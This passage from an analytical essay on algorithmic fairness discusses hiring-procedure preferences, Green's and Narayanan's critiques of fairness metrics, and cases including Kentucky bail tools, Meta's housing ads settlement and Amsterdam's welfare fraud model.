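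Procedure matters much more to people who do not yet know how they will fare. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems and asked which one they would rather be judged by. The systems varied at random in how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants and in what procedures they offered. The table shows how much each change raised the chance that people would choose a system:

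| Change | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A human decides after suggestions from the AI, instead of the AI alone | 28.7 |
| The system wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| A human decides among applicants the AI has let through, instead of the AI alone | 25.7 |
| A human reviews rejections on request | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | 12.9 |
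| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

Job seekers cared about human involvement roughly as much as about cutting wrongful rejections by two-thirds. They cared least about the bias audit, where an employer would normally use fairness metrics.

The experiment also tested whether people want an appeal only to correct mistakes. If so, they should value it more when the system makes three times as many mistakes, but its value changed by less than three points between the lowest and highest error rates. People also valued the audit and human involvement about the same across error rates, though if anything they valued human involvement slightly less at the highest rate.

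This fits the earlier finding that students appreciated a chance to speak even when it came too late to change anything. But there are other explanations. Job seekers may doubt that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes, which would cancel out the greater need for appeals. The choices were also hypothetical, and appealing took applicants no time or effort.

The job seekers chose between systems in advance, whereas the people in the other two experiments reacted to a result. People who might still lose have more reason to care about the procedure than people who have already won.

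### When acceptance is a danger

*For me or against me?* reports six experiments, with 2,794 people in total, on how people react to favourable and unfavourable decisions made by an AI or a human. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) describes research on the same question. People who got a favourable decision thought it fair whoever had made it, but those who got an unfavourable one thought it fairer, and were more willing to accept it, if it came from an AI. This effect disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often copy human biases.

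An employer could make rejections easier to accept without making them fairer. Suppose it wrongly rejects 200 applicants. If 40 complain when a manager signs the letter but only 20 complain when the letter attributes the decision to an AI, the employer's record looks better with the AI letter, although it has wronged just as many people. The employer also has fewer chances to discover its mistakes, and the other applicants have less reason to suspect a pattern.

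A hearing that officials intend to ignore is dangerous because it can make a bad procedure seem fair. Perceptions can also mislead because people who lose may call a good procedure unfair, and those who benefit from a bad one are especially unlikely to report it.

An employer also cannot assume that people who use its system approve of it. In Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt's survey, job seekers' willingness to apply to employers that use AI averaged 3.24 out of 5, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway. Many people who need a job cannot avoid every employer whose methods they distrust.

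An auditor can partly check whether unappealed rejections were correct by having an independent reviewer decide a random sample of them again. If many turn out to be wrong, the lack of appeals shows only that people did not know they had grounds to appeal or did not think it worth the trouble.

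## Whether to correct the model or change the institution

Suppose a court's bail risk tool wrongly flags Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white ones. The court could retrain the tool or change its cut-off. It could also stop jailing people for minor charges, or pay for transport so that fewer defendants miss their hearings. Researchers who work with fairness metrics have mostly studied retraining and cut-offs, but many of their critics would rather start by jailing fewer people and helping defendants get to court.

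### Green's way round the impossibility theorem

Green (2022) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that the conflict between fairness metrics seems impossible to resolve only because researchers study one decision in isolation, an approach he calls formal algorithmic fairness. If a court assumes that it must either jail or release each defendant, and that the groups' reoffending rates will never change, it can only choose which metric to violate.

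Green thinks even a perfect tool would leave an injustice. In the earlier example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, such a tool would satisfy both calibration and equalized odds, but the court would still jail half of group A and a fifth of group B. Green holds that discrimination has put Black Americans at higher risk of committing crimes, so a court using the tool would in effect punish Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

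His alternative, substantive algorithmic fairness, begins by asking whether a disparity reflects a social hierarchy and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, he is content with the ordinary metrics. Otherwise he looks for reforms before and after the decision, and only then considers whether an algorithm could help with them. For bail, his suggestions include these:

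| | Before the decision | After the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Weaken the link between race and risk | Weaken the link between risk and punishment |
| Reforms | Wider access to education, welfare and housing; decriminalizing some behaviour | Jailing fewer people; answering risk with support; limiting the damage jail does to later employment |
| Uses for algorithms | Widening access to those services; clearing old criminal records | Choosing whom to support; documenting racial inequality in the courts |

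Green calls the reforms in the middle column the relational response and those in the last column the structural response. He takes them from egalitarian thinkers, including Anderson and Fishkin.

### Whether the theorem still applies

Green accepts the proof and writes that it is still strictly impossible to satisfy every mathematical definition of fairness at once when judging individuals in an unequal society. But he disputes how much this should limit reformers.

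The relational response works towards one of the theorem's own exceptions, equal base rates. Chouldechova's equation shows what would happen to the tool in the example if group A's base rate fell while 80% of flags stayed correct and the tool still caught 80% of reoffenders:

| Base rate in group A | False positive rate in group A | False positive rate in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 5% |
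| 40% | 13.3% | 5% |
| 30% | 8.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 5% | 5% |

If better schools and housing change a base rate, the gap closes without any change to the tool. But that may take a generation, which is too late to help a defendant who appears in court tomorrow.

The structural response leaves the error rates unequal but changes the consequences of an error. At the original base rates, the tool wrongly flags 100 people in group A and 40 in group B. If a flag leads to jail, 60 more people in group A than in group B are jailed needlessly. If it leads to a lift to court and help with finding work, those 60 people get help they didn't need, and few of them would object. The metrics still conflict, but the unequal errors mostly waste money. The conflict would become serious again if help were scarce, because someone wrongly flagged could then take a place from someone who needed it.

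Green therefore avoids the theorem more than he answers it. His approach reduces the number of decisions in which the theorem matters and the harm it does in those that remain. But a court that still detains some people accused of serious violence has to choose a metric for them, and his approach gives it no new way to choose.

His argument also needs evidence that courts can jail fewer people safely, since otherwise the reform would harm crime victims. He reports that reoffending did not rise in several places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies. He also cites a 2018 study by Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, which found that detention prevents some crime in the short term but makes people more likely to offend later, with no net effect. The evidence from places that changed their policies concerns less serious charges, so it does not show what would happen if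 courts released more people charged with violent crimes.

### Fairness as a category error

Narayanan argues that asking whether an algorithm is fair is close to a category error, because only the whole decision-making system can be fair or unfair. In his view, what happens to people depends on the organization using the model, so the model's statistics are a poor guide to it.

Narayanan connects this mistake with what Selbst and colleagues (2019) called the framing trap. Researchers leave out the social and organizational setting to get a clean mathematical problem, so they test only part of the system that is supposed to be fair. In one of his examples, a college predicts which students will drop out. One student is struggling with her courses, and another plans to leave and found a company. Tutoring would help only the first. The model may be right about both students, and its error rates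 may be equal for every group, but it doesn't predict whom the college could help, which is what the college needed to know.

Narayanan judges that about a decade of work on algorithmic fairness has done very little to prevent harm. He gives three causes. Sometimes a disparity comes from an institution that doesn't work, such as a hiring process that can't identify good workers. In other cases people lack explanations and appeals, as many families did in the Dutch childcare benefits affair, or the disagreement is political.

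Narayanan's example of a political disagreement is how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. The company said it considered cost and efficiency, but an investigation found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a neighbourhood that qualified. Amazon could have adjusted its system to meet any target for this gap, but someone would still have had to decide how far a retailer must go to make up for a history of segregation. Narayanan thinks that decision belongs to democratic politics, including public debate. He also thinks fairness researchers have tried to avoid the argument by presenting contested choices as technical or legal necessities.

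Leaving such questions to politics has a drawback that he partly acknowledges. He notes that redistribution is unpopular in the United States, so a minority that needs it may wait a long time. Antidiscrimination law exists partly to protect people whom a majority would ignore.

*Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* pairs Narayanan's essay with a chapter by the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell. According to the volume's editors, Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, Mitchell argues that making algorithms fair is an important moral aim but impossible in principle, because no AI system can be "absolutely and wholly fair". Neither author expects a perfectly fair algorithm. But an aim can guide people who will never fully reach it, much as doctors try to improve the health of patients they cannot cure. If fairness is an aim of this kind, a developer who narrows a gap in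 errors may have made progress, though if Narayanan is right, the developer can't know this without finding out how the institution treats people afterwards.

The earlier diabetes example favours Mitchell's side. Adding race to that model would prevent many Asian patients from missing a worthwhile screening, as long as clinics follow the model's recommendations. When an institution acts on a score directly and predictably, we can infer much about what happens to people from the model's properties. In an earlier textbook, Narayanan and his co-authors described metrics as diagnostics that can alert people to a discriminatory system. That description fits the diabetes case better than calling the whole question a category error.

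### Designing an algorithmic bureaucracy

Narayanan wants researchers to study "algorithmic bureaucracies", his term for public or private organizations where people and software together set goals, turn them into policies and apply those policies to individuals.

Software makes the first of these tasks harder. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom observed that administrators seldom agree on values in advance, and that they instead compare particular policies and settle on one, often for different reasons. Programmers can't train a predictive model without a stated goal, so if officials haven't agreed on one, the programmers may choose whatever is easiest to measure. Narayanan thinks something similar has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have given more weight to the total benefit from the organs than to other moral considerations, with little public debate.

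When choosing a policy, an institution could also ask whether it needs a better prediction at all. Suppose a city has €1 million for grants of €1,000. If it spent €200,000 on a model, it could make 800 grants, and if 90% of them went to people in serious need, it would help 720 such people. With a cruder rule, perhaps only 75% of grants would go to people in serious need, but the city could make 1,000 grants and help 750. Narayanan cites work by Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, widening access does more good than improving the model. An audit of the model's error rates would not show whether this is the case.

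People who apply a policy need some discretion, because no policy covers every case. Judges who override a risk score often have a moral reason that the score omits, such as the lower culpability of a young defendant. But discretion doesn't reliably improve predictions. In one study Narayanan describes, only 10% of judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it.

He also imagines software that could explain its decisions, handle simple appeals and pass unfamiliar cases to a person. Such software might make procedural protections cheap enough that institutions would stop resisting them, although in 2025 he thought it was some way off.

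Most of this is a research programme that regulators can't yet turn into a test. An auditor with the right records can calculate a false positive rate in an afternoon, but finding out how a whole welfare office treats people could take years.

### What judges do with a score

Kentucky's courts show why the wider study can be worthwhile. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson (2018), whose findings Narayanan quotes, studied what happened when the state introduced risk assessment for bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants, which she attributed to judges in mostly white rural counties becoming more lenient than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within the same county, releases rose by similar amounts for both races.

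A hypothetical state with two counties shows how this can happen:

| | Released before the tool | Released with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Rural county (900 white and 100 Black defendants) | 50% | 70% |
| Urban county (500 white and 500 Black defendants) | 50% | 55% |
| All white defendants | 50% | 64.6% |
| All Black defendants | 50% | 57.5% |

Each judge in this state treats Black and white defendants alike, and the tool may have equal error rates for both groups, but a new seven-point gap opens between them. Retraining the tool would not close the gap. The state would have to find out why urban judges ignored the scores, or set a rule for when a low score leads to release.

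Albright's study of Kentucky, described earlier, found that judges more often overrode the tool's recommendations to the disadvantage of Black defendants. The two studies differ over how much individual judges were to blame, but in both, the gap came from what judges did after they had the score.

Even if judges followed the scores exactly, someone would have to decide how high a risk justifies jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided this question in their New York simulation by holding either crime or the number of people in jail constant. Stevenson and Sandra Mayson (2022) addressed it by asking survey respondents to choose between being the victim of a particular crime and spending a given time in jail. Respondents regarded even short periods in jail as very harmful, and Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detaining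 them.

The reasoning is a comparison of expected harms. Detention does more good than harm only if

chance of the crime × harm of the crime > harm of detention

Suppose people consider a month in jail as bad as being robbed. If a court jails 100 defendants for a month and 80 of them would otherwise have committed a robbery, it prevents 80 robberies by imposing harm equal to 100 robberies. Few tools predict anything nearly that well.

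Most people who answer such a survey can only imagine what jail is like. Many would also give more weight to a victim's safety than to the freedom of someone who would have committed the crime. But defendants at this stage have not been convicted, and some of those jailed would have harmed nobody. If Stevenson and Mayson are even roughly right, courts should detain far fewer people for predicted risk, and the choice between metrics would affect far fewer cases.

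### Meta's housing ads

Narayanan accepts that correcting an algorithm sometimes works. Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after finding that it was biased by gender, and British police changed a risk tool because of concerns that it disproportionately flagged people from poorer neighbourhoods. He credits public scrutiny and legal pressure for such corrections.

He also lists a change at Meta, which owns Facebook. The US Department of Justice accused the company of discrimination in how its software decided which users saw housing ads. Under a 2022 settlement, Meta introduced its Variance Reduction System to reduce disparities in who sees those ads.

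Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta’s Ad Delivery* that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without meaningfully improving anyone's access to housing. The settlement counts impressions, the number of times an ad appears, rather than the number of people who see it. If 500 men see an ad once each and 100 women see it five times each, the impressions are equal, but five times as many men have seen the ad. Meta could also level down. If an ad reaches 600 white users and 400 Black users, showing it to 200 fewer white users would make the numbers equal without helping anyone. The terms also let Meta apply its system only to small advertisers.

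These faults lie in how the settlement defined success. A better settlement could avoid them by counting people, forbidding levelling down and covering every advertiser. Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* sets out the choices involved to help lawyers and enforcement agencies challenge such discrimination more effectively. The problem extends beyond housing, since researchers have found racial discrimination in how Meta delivers ads for schools.

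The case therefore supports stricter correction at least as much as wider reform. But an ad is useful only to someone who can afford the apartment, so Young's Sandy, who couldn't pay the deposit, would gain little from seeing more ads.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tried much harder than most institutions to make a model fair. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. In Rotterdam, an algorithm had ranked welfare recipients partly on their clothing and fluency in Dutch, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

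Amsterdam's model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out the welfare applications that needed investigating, a task that caseworkers did by hand. Being investigated can be an ordeal, because officials can demand bank records and visit people's homes. In more than half of cases, they find nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with errors. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 facts about each person. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them.

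The city also chose its metric carefully. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that figure for the first version of the model, along with three others:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
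|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants (the city's metric) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with no need for investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the last suggests the opposite. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst by the city's own metric, with a rate almost twice that of applicants with a Western nationality.

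The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among applications that needed investigating, it gave more weight to those from Western applicants and less to those from non-Western applicants. It did the reverse for applications that were in order. In tests, the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups almost disappeared. But the gap on the last row's measure grew, and so did the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

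In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 real applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications with problems. The city ended the pilot that November.

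A pilot of this size can't show conclusively that the correction failed. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, or 22% more women than men. Even if it were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in five. Lighthouse also points out that the cut-off was probably too low, because more than half the cases in the training data needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of wrongful flags, but it might not have removed the new bias. The project's manager wanted another year to work on it.

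Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, about the project. The council's feedback persuaded the city to use fewer facts and to leave out age. But in March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project, arguing that the model was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Officials went ahead anyway. Council members were more worried about benefits that didn't keep up with living costs, constant demands for paperwork and the city's distrust of them.

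Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied. His suggestion is close to what Green recommends. Building the algorithm would take much the same skills and data, and someone flagged by mistake would get an unnecessary letter instead of a home visit.

Supporters of metrics can also cite this case. The city's tests found a problem before it adopted the model permanently. They also showed that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others, which might otherwise have gone unmeasured. When the city dropped the model, it went back to relying on those caseworkers, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on their biases. One of the model's developers pointed out that returning to a biased human process was also a decision.

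Amsterdam could reweight its data, but changing the institution was partly beyond its power. A spokesperson said that the national welfare system creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people. Only the national government could change that law. The city could still have spent the roughly €535,000 that the project cost on something else, such as hiring more staff to contact people personally, which one council member said a colleague had suggested.

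### Hiring audits and the fear of small fixes

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to have a bias audit before using AI to screen workers, Lighthouse Reports notes. An audit can reveal that a tool rejects one group more often than another, but it doesn't have to show that the tool works. Software that picked 20 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women at random would select both groups at the same rate, even though its choices had nothing to do with who could do the job.

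Narayanan suspects that some hiring products are not much better than this. He knows of no vendor that has let outsiders test whether its tool predicts job performance. Journalists testing Retorio, which assesses applicants from video, got much higher scores by digitally adding a bookshelf or glasses to the same recording. Vendors still advertise their bias audits to employers. The applicants assessed by such software tend to be seeking jobs in shops and call centres, and the engineers who build it are rarely assessed by it themselves.

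Antidiscrimination law does little about a useless test that treats every group alike. Under *Griggs*, an employer doesn't have to show that a requirement relates to the work unless it disproportionately excludes a protected group. A city could close this gap by requiring evidence of validity as well as a bias audit. This would be a modest reform, and still a form of auditing.

Narayanan calls the fairness fix "a bandage for a bandage", because the software already distracts employers from a hiring process that doesn't work. Many critics go further and say that small fixes block larger ones, which he grants is hard to test. The vendors' publicity fits the claim, since audits seem to have helped them avoid questions about whether their products work. Amsterdam fits it less well, because the audit there helped end the project, although no larger reform followed. Researchers could compare courts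 that adopted risk tools with similar courts that didn't, and see which later jailed fewer people. But this comparison could mislead, because courts that were already planning reforms might be more likely to adopt a tool.

Without better evidence that correcting a model delays reform, the possibility is a weak reason to withhold a correction from someone it would help now. An applicant whom a biased model rejects this week gains nothing from a better labour market in ten years. The argument for withholding a correction is stronger when correction and reform compete for the same money or attention, as they did in Amsterdam.

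Green partly answers the complaint that structural reform is too slow. He wants reformers to choose among many small changes, each useful by itself, based on which are desirable, likely to work and politically achievable. For example, a court could stop detaining people for misdemeanours without first ending racial inequality. He admits that opponents will resist and that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust.

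In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) propose replacing fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics. Green warned that earlier proposals of this kind would generally conflict with American antidiscrimination law because they give up predictive parity in favour of other measures. Hellman might be less pessimistic, since she thinks the law allows more use of race than many designers assume.

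### American policy in 2026

Correcting a model is often quicker than changing the institution, but companies may not do it unless someone can make them. In the United States, federal pressure on them has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, which don't require proof of intent to discriminate. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights regulations for organizations that receive federal funds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later made the similar change to its equal credit rule described earlier. The administration has also withdrawn the previous government's blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and, as Pulitzer Center reports, removed considerations of equity and fairness at the national level.

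The president cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. In 2015 the Supreme Court recognized such claims under the Fair Housing Act. Workers and tenants can therefore still sue, and states and cities can enforce their own laws. But a rejected applicant rarely has the data to prove a disparity. Lenders told Black and colleagues that they looked for fairer models mainly because regulators inspected them. If the inspections stop, even a small correction to a model may depend on the kind of political argument that Narayanan says fairness researchers hoped to avoid.
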